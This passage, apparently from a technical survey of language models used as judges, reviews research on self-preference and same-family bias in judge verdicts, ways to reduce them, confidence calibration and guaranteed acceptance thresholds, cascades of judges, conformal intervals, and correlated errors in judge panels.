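That 86% may overstate the bias, because a problem hard enough to defeat a model as a solver may also defeat it as a judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this with the substitution used in the thought experiment. For questions on which a judge's answer had lost to a rival's, they put in another model's answer that had also lost to that rival. They count as self-preference only the difference

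$$\Delta = P(\text{picks own losing answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's losing answer})$$

Across all of Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, the control removed 89.6% of the measured effect. On MATH500, the 11 judges had given their own wrong answers an average probability of 39%. After subtraction, 2 points remained, and seven of the judges were slightly below zero. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the average fell from 49% to 7 points, but the judges differed widely. Seven of the 11 still had a statistically significant bias, including Llama-3.3-70B at 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B at 19. The researchers suggest that the judges may have a learned preference for certain ways of arguing, which would matter more in the explanations on MMLU.

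Self-preference may still matter for helpfulness and style, despite the near-zero average on MATH500. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 judges showed none after the control, but Qwen2.5-32B still showed a 12-point preference for its own answers and Gemma-2-9B a 23-point one. The bias reversed on the two collections of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own losing summary than another model's.

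These open-ended figures are less reliable than the mathematical ones. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so other language models decided which answer had lost. Losing summaries can also differ in quality, since one may lose narrowly and another badly, whereas two wrong solutions to an equation are both wrong. If the substitute was usually better than the judge's own losing answer, the control would hide real self-preference, and if it was usually worse, the control would exaggerate it.

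Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality by using only pairs of nearly equal answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When the 20 models judged these pairs, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −23, meaning it favoured other models' answers.

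The baseline the researchers subtract can't remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although they say it does. It is calculated from comparisons between other models' answers, and their formula counts each pair from both sides. A preference for one answer therefore cancels out, and the baseline measures only the judge's consistency. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

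### What an authorship label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing prose. Each of ten models chose 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including coherence. Even without any prose, simple software could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

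Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied. They also found no significant effect in a separate analysis that kept all ten judges.

Next, they told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". They used selections that the judge had previously scored almost equally, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average and 0.29 points higher for coherence. The true source made no significant difference.

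Six judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. When the test was repeated with full research proposals, a self-label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

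Showing model names had the opposite effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer on 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, but a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognize the name as its own. Seeing names may also lead judges to take each model's reputation into account.

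### Models of the same family

A judge may also favour answers from other models in its own family. *Who Judges Matters* tested this in four families, with no judge grading its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
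|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The table compares different judges on the same answers, and by that measure Qwen and Yi have the same bias. The usual calculation instead compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. It gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Judges' bias towards their own family remained after the researchers allowed for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs.

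Familiarity could explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect, since something else could make the text both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge.

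Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much, because the judges they tested did not favour their own characteristic selections. But the judges hadn't written the sentences they rated, so the result is weak evidence about how a model rates its own prose.

### Remedies

Removing the authors' names is easy, and the label experiments are a good reason to do it, especially when a prompt would otherwise tell the judge that an answer is its own. But the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even without names, so hiding authorship properly also requires changing the text.

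Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. The answers were short explanations of a choice in a multiple-choice reading test. Judges became less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. But the gains were modest. Mistral-Small-24B picked the rival's correct answer over its own wrong one 26.8% of the time before the edit and 33.5% after.

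Self-preference increased under a more thorough disguise, in which each judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words so that both answers had the same style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with. Rewording cannot remove this kind of bias, because a misreading that leads a model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right when the model judges it. Something similar could happen on the sleep question, where a model that considers sympathy essential would both write sympathetic answers and reward them.

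Rewriting both answers in a third model's style has worked better in some tests. In an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, it cut the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. This doesn't work for grading style, because rewriting replaces the style that the developer wants to grade.

Using a judge from another developer prevents a model from grading itself or another model from its family, and it needs no editing. Developers who use a panel can leave out a judge's verdict whenever a model from that judge's family is competing. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel with one judge from a competitor's family reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. An outside judge may still share other errors with the model it replaces.

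If no outside judge is available, the developer can change how the judge works. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked strongly biased judges to choose the better answer on each of five qualities and took the majority choice, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The original method scored each answer by itself, so switching to pairwise comparison may account for part of the improvement. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the judge reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the control for ordinary mistakes, found inconsistent results, with self-preference increasing in some Qwen models.

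Researchers can also change the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in these numbers that separated biased verdicts from unbiased ones, and used it to shift the activations while the model judged. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three of the four versions of the method reversed 97% of the verdicts in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary. But they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the verdicts in which it had rightly done so, which means they mostly pushed the judge away from its own summaries regardless of quality. A written reminder about the bias corrected none of the wrong verdicts. Further training on examples corrected 49% of them and reversed only 11% of the justified ones.

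## One judge's confidence and when to trust it

Some of a judge's verdicts will be wrong even after a developer has dealt with its known biases. If the developer could tell which verdicts were doubtful, people would need to read only those. A verdict's confidence is a number that estimates how likely people are to agree with the verdict. For the sleep question, a judge might return B with a confidence of 0.8.

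### What makes a confidence score useful

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often people actually agree with it. If it attaches 0.8 to 100 verdicts and people agree with 80 of them, its confidence is right at that level. If people agree with only 60, the judge is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

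$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts fall in band $b$, $a_b$ is the share of them that people agree with, and $c_b$ is the judge's average confidence in them.

A well-calibrated judge can still fail to show which verdicts are doubtful. Suppose people agree with 75% of a judge's verdicts and the judge reports a confidence of 0.75 for every one. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't help the developer choose which verdicts to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

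Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found a similar case with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. The confidence the judge stated when asked was better calibrated than the probability it gave its answer, with a calibration error of 0.146 against 0.239. But the stated confidence was useless for deciding which verdicts to trust, because its AUROC was 0.497, about what chance would give, compared with 0.658 for the answer probability.

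### Four sources of confidence

The confidence measure that takes the least extra computation is the judge's answer probabilities. A judge that must reply A or B gives each letter a probability before it produces one, and the probability of the chosen letter can serve as its confidence. G-Eval uses the same kind of number to compute its weighted scores. But many current models don't offer these probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

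Any model can state its confidence as a number when prompted, but the evidence on how good that number is varies greatly by model. Badshah and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of comparisons, and the AUROC of stated confidence never rose above 0.502. GPT-6 did far better in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), where its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and 0.907 on JudgeBench's objective questions.

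The prompt also affects how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Hsiao asked for a true-or-false verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100, then added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding. Ten models used these prompts to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The calibration error fell for all ten, for example from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The warning produced nearly all of this improvement. With the full prompt, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average for the older models and rose by 0.7 for the newer ones.

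Hsiao also tested the grading of summaries, including their coherence. Scores built from stated confidence followed the experts' ratings more closely with each newer GPT model, while G-Eval's results fluctuated. This is good evidence for using stated confidence to score summaries, but it doesn't show that low confidence identifies a wrong verdict about coherence.

A third source is repetition. If a judge picks B in eleven of twenty runs, the developer can treat 0.55 as its confidence in B. Running the judge again with the answers in the opposite order is more informative, because it also exposes order bias. Badshah and colleagues average the two probabilities that the judge gives to answer A:

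$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}}\right)$$

If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which is much less certain than 0.95. On MT-Bench, averaging over the two orders raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777 for Qwen2.5-14B but only from 0.741 to 0.744 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The fourth source is a set of prompts that imitate different annotators. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, call their version Simulated Annotators. Each prompt shows the judge a few comparisons with the choices one real annotator made, and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. With $N$ imitated annotators, the confidence is

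$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\left(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from annotator } j\right)$$

where $y$ is either of the two possible verdicts on pair $x$. If the imitated annotators favour different answers, the average moves towards 0.5. Jung and colleagues used five annotators with five examples each and compared the method with simpler signals. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval's chat answers and on summaries of Reddit posts:

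| Source of confidence | Chat: calibration error | Chat: AUROC | Summaries: calibration error | Summaries: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Imitated annotators, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Imitated annotators, real choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

For the third row, the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. On chat, most of the improvement remained, so it probably came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. On summaries, the ranking hardly improved unless the prompts contained real choices.

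The method did less well when Badshah and colleagues tried it on two Qwen2.5 models, ranking verdicts worse than plain answer probabilities on all three test sets. One likely reason is that they counted the votes of five simulated annotators instead of averaging probabilities, which leaves only three confidence levels (0.6, 0.8 and 1). *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) is part of a newer effort to replace such improvised signals with estimates that have theoretical guarantees.

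### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Repeated runs cannot reveal a stable bias, such as a preference for longer answers, so a biased judge may have a confidence of 1 in a wrong verdict. Answer probabilities have the same weakness, because a strong bias gives the wrong verdict a high probability.

Decider, the model that returns probabilities and no text, gave identical verdicts and probabilities when Rao and Callison-Burch sent it a sample of items a second time. But on ratings of whole chatbot conversations, it matched the human label only 41.1% of the time, compared with 64.9% for an individual human rater.

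Overconfidence is common among larger models too. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that verdicts from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 clustered between 90% and 100% confidence, while their accuracy was well below that. A developer therefore can't assume that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, accepting every verdict with an answer probability of at least 0.9 kept the error rate below 10% in only 1 of 12 combinations of judge and test set. On MT-Bench, the error rate was between 18% and 25%.

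### A threshold with a promise

Jung and colleagues use human verdicts to choose a confidence threshold, $\lambda$. Their basic rule accepts the judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is at least $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains, giving no verdict on that item. Coverage is the share of items on which the rule accepts a verdict. A higher threshold usually makes the accepted verdicts more reliable but reduces coverage.

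The developer first chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the aim is for at least 90% of accepted verdicts to match the human majority:

$$\Pr\left(\text{judge matches the human majority} \mid c(x) \geq \lambda\right) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

To find a suitable threshold $\lambda$, the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of items that people have already labelled. Any sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so the promise includes a second number, $\delta$, which limits the risk of choosing a threshold for which the promise fails. With $\delta$ = 0.1, the promise holds for the thresholds chosen from at least 90% of calibration sets.

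Suppose the judge accepts $n$ items in the calibration set and disagrees with people on $k$ of them. The observed rate, $k/n$, may be lower than the true rate through luck. Jung and colleagues therefore use an upper bound:

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\left\{R : \Pr\left(\text{Bin}(n, R) \leq k\right) \geq \delta\right\}$$

$\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ items if each item has a probability $R$ of producing a disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would occur at least 10% of the time.

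For example, a judge might accept 200 calibration items with 12 disagreements, while another accepts 50 with 3. Both have an observed disagreement rate of 6%, but the upper bound is about 9% for the first and 13% for the second, so only the first meets a 10% limit. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer disagreements only about 3% of the time, but a sample of 50 would contain 3 or fewer about 25% of the time. With 50 accepted items, the second judge could have at most one disagreement and still meet the limit.

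*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calculates the bound as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. For the first judge, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.9, 13, 188) gives about 0.088.

The developer repeats this calculation at lower and lower thresholds, and stops when the bound exceeds the limit. An invented calibration set of 400 comparisons might give these results:

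| Threshold | Items accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 140 | 7 | 5.0% | 8.3% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% | No |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.85, which accepts half of the items. A developer who looked only at the observed rate would have lowered it further, to 0.80 or below.

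Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the guarantee valid. If the developer tried many thresholds and picked whichever looked best, each extra attempt would be another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. With a fixed order, a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The search needs to start at a threshold that accepts enough calibration items to pass. With both limits at 10%, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 items cannot pass even if there are no disagreements.

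### The cascade of judges

A developer can save money by starting with a cheap judge and escalating only the items with low-confidence judgments to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues used a cascade of Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. The cascade accepts the first judgment with high enough confidence and abstains if there is none.

Each judge needs its own threshold. The developer sets the second judge's threshold using only calibration items that the first declined, because those are the ones it will receive in use, and the third judge's using only items that the first two declined. The developer also splits $\delta$, the total allowed probability of failure, equally among the judges, so with three judges and a $\delta$ of 10%, each threshold may fail with a probability of about 3.3%. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it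 can exceed $\alpha$ only if at least one judge's rate does. The chance of that is at most the sum of the three failure probabilities, which is 10%.

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade with 500 calibration items, repeating each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade covered 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. On chat answers, with a target of 85%, it covered 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of the splits. The models are now old, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

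Simpler rules failed far more often. Taking GPT-4-turbo's answer probability at face value covered 89.6% of the summaries but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Using the observed disagreement rate without an upper bound covered 57.7% of the summaries and met the target in 47.5% of splits, about as expected from a threshold chosen to meet the limit exactly. The upper bound therefore reduced coverage very little here.

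On chat, the two cheaper models judged most of the items the cascade accepted, and GPT-4-turbo judged only 17.5%. But imitating five annotators requires five calls to each judge, so the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as calling GPT-4-turbo once for every item. With one imitated annotator, the cost fell to about two-thirds of that single-call baseline, and coverage dropped only slightly, to 60.9%.

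The items on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 chat comparisons. The share of verdicts for the more popular answer averaged 0.902 on accepted items and 0.815 on abstained ones. The second figure reflects less agreement than it seems to, because raters choosing at random would average between about 0.69 and 0.75 in groups of this size. Accepted and abstained items did not differ significantly in how similar their answers were in length or wording, so the cascade wasn't simply abstaining on pairs that looked alike.

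*SCOPE*, by Badshah and colleagues, gives a looser guarantee. It keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one particular set may have a higher error rate. With a 10% limit, each correct verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a score and each error subtracts 0.9, and a threshold is acceptable if the score is at least 1. The judge with 3 errors in 50 scores 4.7 − 2.7 = 2, so it passes this test even though it failed the stricter one. On MT-Bench, the method accepted between 25% and 54% of verdicts at a 10% limit, depending on the judge. At a 5% limit, even Llama-3.1-70B had only 7% of its verdicts accepted.

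### What the promise leaves out

The guarantee applies only to accepted items. At 55.7% coverage, a developer with 10,000 summaries would still have about 4,400 without a verdict. Jung and colleagues' cascade escalates only to stronger models. Sending the remaining items to people would be an additional step, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the reviewers' decisions.

The guarantee also covers only average agreement across the accepted items. A judge that agrees with people on 97% of accepted travel questions and 75% of accepted medical ones could meet a 90% target if travel questions were common enough. A developer who cares about a particular group of items needs to check that group separately, with enough labels to give a useful bound.

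The calibration items must resemble the items the judge will grade later. Jung and colleagues tried a mild mismatch, calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met its target in over 90% of splits, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The questions came from the same source, so this is little evidence that calibration would hold up in a larger shift, such as from chat to school essays. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

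Finally, the method treats the human majority as correct, so a six-to-four split like the one on the sleep question counts the same as a unanimous verdict. Majorities can also be unreliable when there are few raters. Jung and colleagues calibrated on chat data with only one human verdict per item, so the guarantee there covers agreement with one person, not with a majority.

### Intervals for scores on a scale

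A threshold suits verdicts that are either right or wrong. For a score from 1 to 5, it is more useful to know how far the human score might be from the judge's. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine ways of answering this with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into an interval around a new score. A 90% interval promises that

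$$\Pr\left(\text{human score lies in the interval}\right) \geq 0.9$$

provided that the new items resemble the calibration items.

In the simplest version, the developer takes 99 answers with human scores, calculates how far the judge's score was from the human score on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error is the margin for a 90% interval. If that error is 1.2 and the judge gives a new answer 3.4, the interval runs from 2.2 to 4.6. If people can only give whole-number ratings, the developer can shorten the interval to 3–4 without losing any possible rating.

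This version cannot identify doubtful items, because every interval has the same width before rounding. Most of the methods that Sheng and colleagues tested let the width vary. One trains software to predict a low and a high estimate of the human score from the judge's underlying scores for the five ratings. The calibration step then moves both ends of every interval outwards (or inwards) by the same amount, so that the intervals contain the human score often enough. An item with similarly high underlying scores for 2 and 5 can now have a wider interval than one whose scores strongly favour 4.

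With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this method's intervals for the coherence of news summaries contained the experts' average score 93% of the time, but their average width was 2.87 points. On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval that wide would not separate a mediocre summary from a good one. The intervals for consistency with the article were narrower, with an average width of 1.15 points, but this may be due more to the data than to the judge, since the experts gave most of these summaries a 5 for consistency. Some other methods produced narrower intervals for coherence, but the narrowest, at 2.41 points, contained the experts' average score only 83% of the time.

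A developer could send an item to a person whenever its interval is wider than, say, 2 points. If the score only decides whether an answer passes, it makes more sense to send the items whose interval contains the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, an interval from 4 to 5 needs no review, while one from 3 to 4 does. Either way, the 90% guarantee applies to all items together and may not hold for those left after the doubtful ones go to review, so the developer should check those against human scores too.

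Sheng and colleagues also suggest using the midpoint of the interval as the score, and found that it came closer to human ratings than the judge's original score. Showing the interval to the judge and asking it to score again did not reliably help.

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, extends the method to a panel of three judges: GPT-4o mini, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each judge produces its own interval, and a weighted average of the lower ends and of the upper ends gives a combined interval, $[L, U]$. Judges that have agreed more with the rest of the panel in the past get more weight. Averaging breaks the original promise, so Liu restores it with a second calibration on separate human-labelled items. For each item with human score $Y$, the calculation is

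$$s = \max(L - Y,\; Y - U)$$

which is positive if the human score lies outside the combined interval. The 90% quantile of these values is then the amount by which to widen every interval on both sides.

The width of the combined interval is a poor measure of disagreement between the judges, even though the method aims to capture that disagreement. If two equally weighted judges give intervals of 1–2 and 4–5, the average is 2.5–3.5, which is as narrow as each judge's own interval. The second calibration doesn't make the disagreement visible either, because it widens every item's interval by the same amount. A developer who wants to find items the judges disagree on should also look at the distance between their individual scores.

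### Accepting confident verdicts from a cheap judge

JEV-as-a-Judge tests the accept-or-escalate idea with current models. JEV is a commercial model from TypeSafe, of the same kind as Decider. In their main tests, Li and colleagues used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. JEV cost about 4 cents per thousand judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6.

JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 judgments from RewardBench, JudgeBench and a set of factual answers. On these, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% against 94.4%). On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. The confidence score was therefore good at identifying the items on which it was worth paying for GPT-6, the more expensive judge.

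Li and colleagues also used 96 of the answer pairs to choose a confidence threshold of 0.9, then tested it on 1,610 of the others. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 judged the 31.5% on which JEV's average confidence was below the threshold. The combination scored 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. These figures mostly reflect RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the combination sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6 and scored 92.2%, compared with 93.0% for GPT-6 alone.

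A live test on 570 further pairs was harder. JEV alone scored 76.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. For each of the two sources of pairs, Li and colleagues chose a threshold using 100 labelled examples. They required a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to be at most two points, which led to thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

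The pessimistic estimate serves much the same purpose here as the upper bound in Trust or Escalate, and it made a similar difference. In a simulation with about 100 labels, thresholds based on the observed loss alone lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. With the pessimistic estimate, this happened in about 5% of trials, and in under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

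JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, its error rate was 7.9% on such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was also the more elaborate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 nearly solved this problem, but would have required escalating 76% of the pairs. No threshold would have helped when the task was to detect false statements in 200 general chatbot responses with no reference text. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96.

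Most of this evidence concerns answers that are correct or incorrect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested JEV on open-ended dimensions, including the helpfulness of assistants' replies and the quality of dialogues. The AUROC of its confidence was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of their seven sets of ratings, and 0.49 on learners' essays. Li and colleagues had measured 0.88 on RewardBench. These figures suggest that confidence is a much weaker guide to verdicts on helpfulness or style, although they aren't strictly comparable, because choosing the right level on a scale is harder than choosing between two answers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, other model judges also repeated most of JEV's confident errors, so a stronger model may not correct them. Li and colleagues escalated only to other language models, and they leave a final stage of human review as an open question.

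## Disagreement between judges and the errors they share

A judge with a stable bias can be confident and wrong, because the same model produces both its verdict and its confidence. A second judge seems to offer an outside check. If two judges choose different answers from the same pair, one of them disagrees with the human majority, and a person can read both answers and decide which is better.

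### The argument from disagreement

The case for reviewing disagreements has three steps:

1. Different judges make their mistakes on different items.
2. So when one judge is wrong, another will usually give a different verdict.
3. So people who review only the disagreements will find most of the mistakes.

Suppose two judges each compare 1,000 pairs of answers and each gets 200 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both judges are wrong on about 40 pairs and exactly one is wrong on about 320. Reviewers who read those 320 pairs would find about 160 of each judge's 200 mistakes.

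Suppose eight copies of Judge 1 replace the second judge. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, all nine copies agree on all 1,000 pairs, including the 200 they get wrong, so no pairs go to reviewers. The argument therefore depends entirely on its first step, and adding judges does not make that step true.

Copies of a judge sometimes disagree because models generate text partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 86% consistency for repeated runs of one judge and 76% agreement between different judges. If the two figures are comparable, randomness could account for more than half of the disagreement between judges. Disagreements between copies may point to close calls, but they cannot reveal a bias that every copy has.

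Real judges fall somewhere between independence and copying. If two judges choose between two answers and have the same error rate $e$, then

$$\Pr(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e + \varphi(1 - e)$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their errors, 0 for independent judges and 1 for copies. With an error rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 0.52. Reviewing the disagreements would then find only 96 of Judge 1's 200 mistakes.

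### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels when most developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. Its panel had three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's majority verdict agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. On open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the panel averaged its members' scores, its ranking of systems correlated with the users' ranking at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

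This was good evidence that three cheap judges could replace one expensive judge. It was weaker evidence for the value of voting, because the panel's kappa was never more than 0.014 above its best member's, and on one set it was slightly lower. GPT-4's prompt also hurt its results. Adding an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

Verga and colleagues measured how good the combined verdicts were, but a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning of errors needs to know whether the items judges disagree on are the ones they get wrong.

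### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

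Kohli marked each judge's verdicts 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between the marks for every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation. The formula comes from comparing variances. The average of $n$ independent marks, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. With $k$ correlated marks, the variance of the average is

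$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}\right)$$

and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent marks that would give the same variance. Nine independent judges count as nine votes, and nine copies count as one. For Kohli's panel the result is

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Adding more judges with the same average correlation would help little, because the formula limits the number of effective votes to 1/0.391, or about 2.56. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average. Ten people drawn at random from the 100 would provide about 5.8 by the same formula, although that estimate treats people as interchangeable.

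The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounted for difficulty by sorting items into only three bands, based on how much people disagreed about them. Some items within a band may still have been harder for every model, so difficulty may explain more of the gap between the actual and simulated results than the 6.8% Kohli estimates. With ten bands, the estimate rises to 13.5%. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on disagreement to find errors will miss a mistake that every judge makes.

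Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and averaged 0.389 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each company had 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's effective votes to 1.94.

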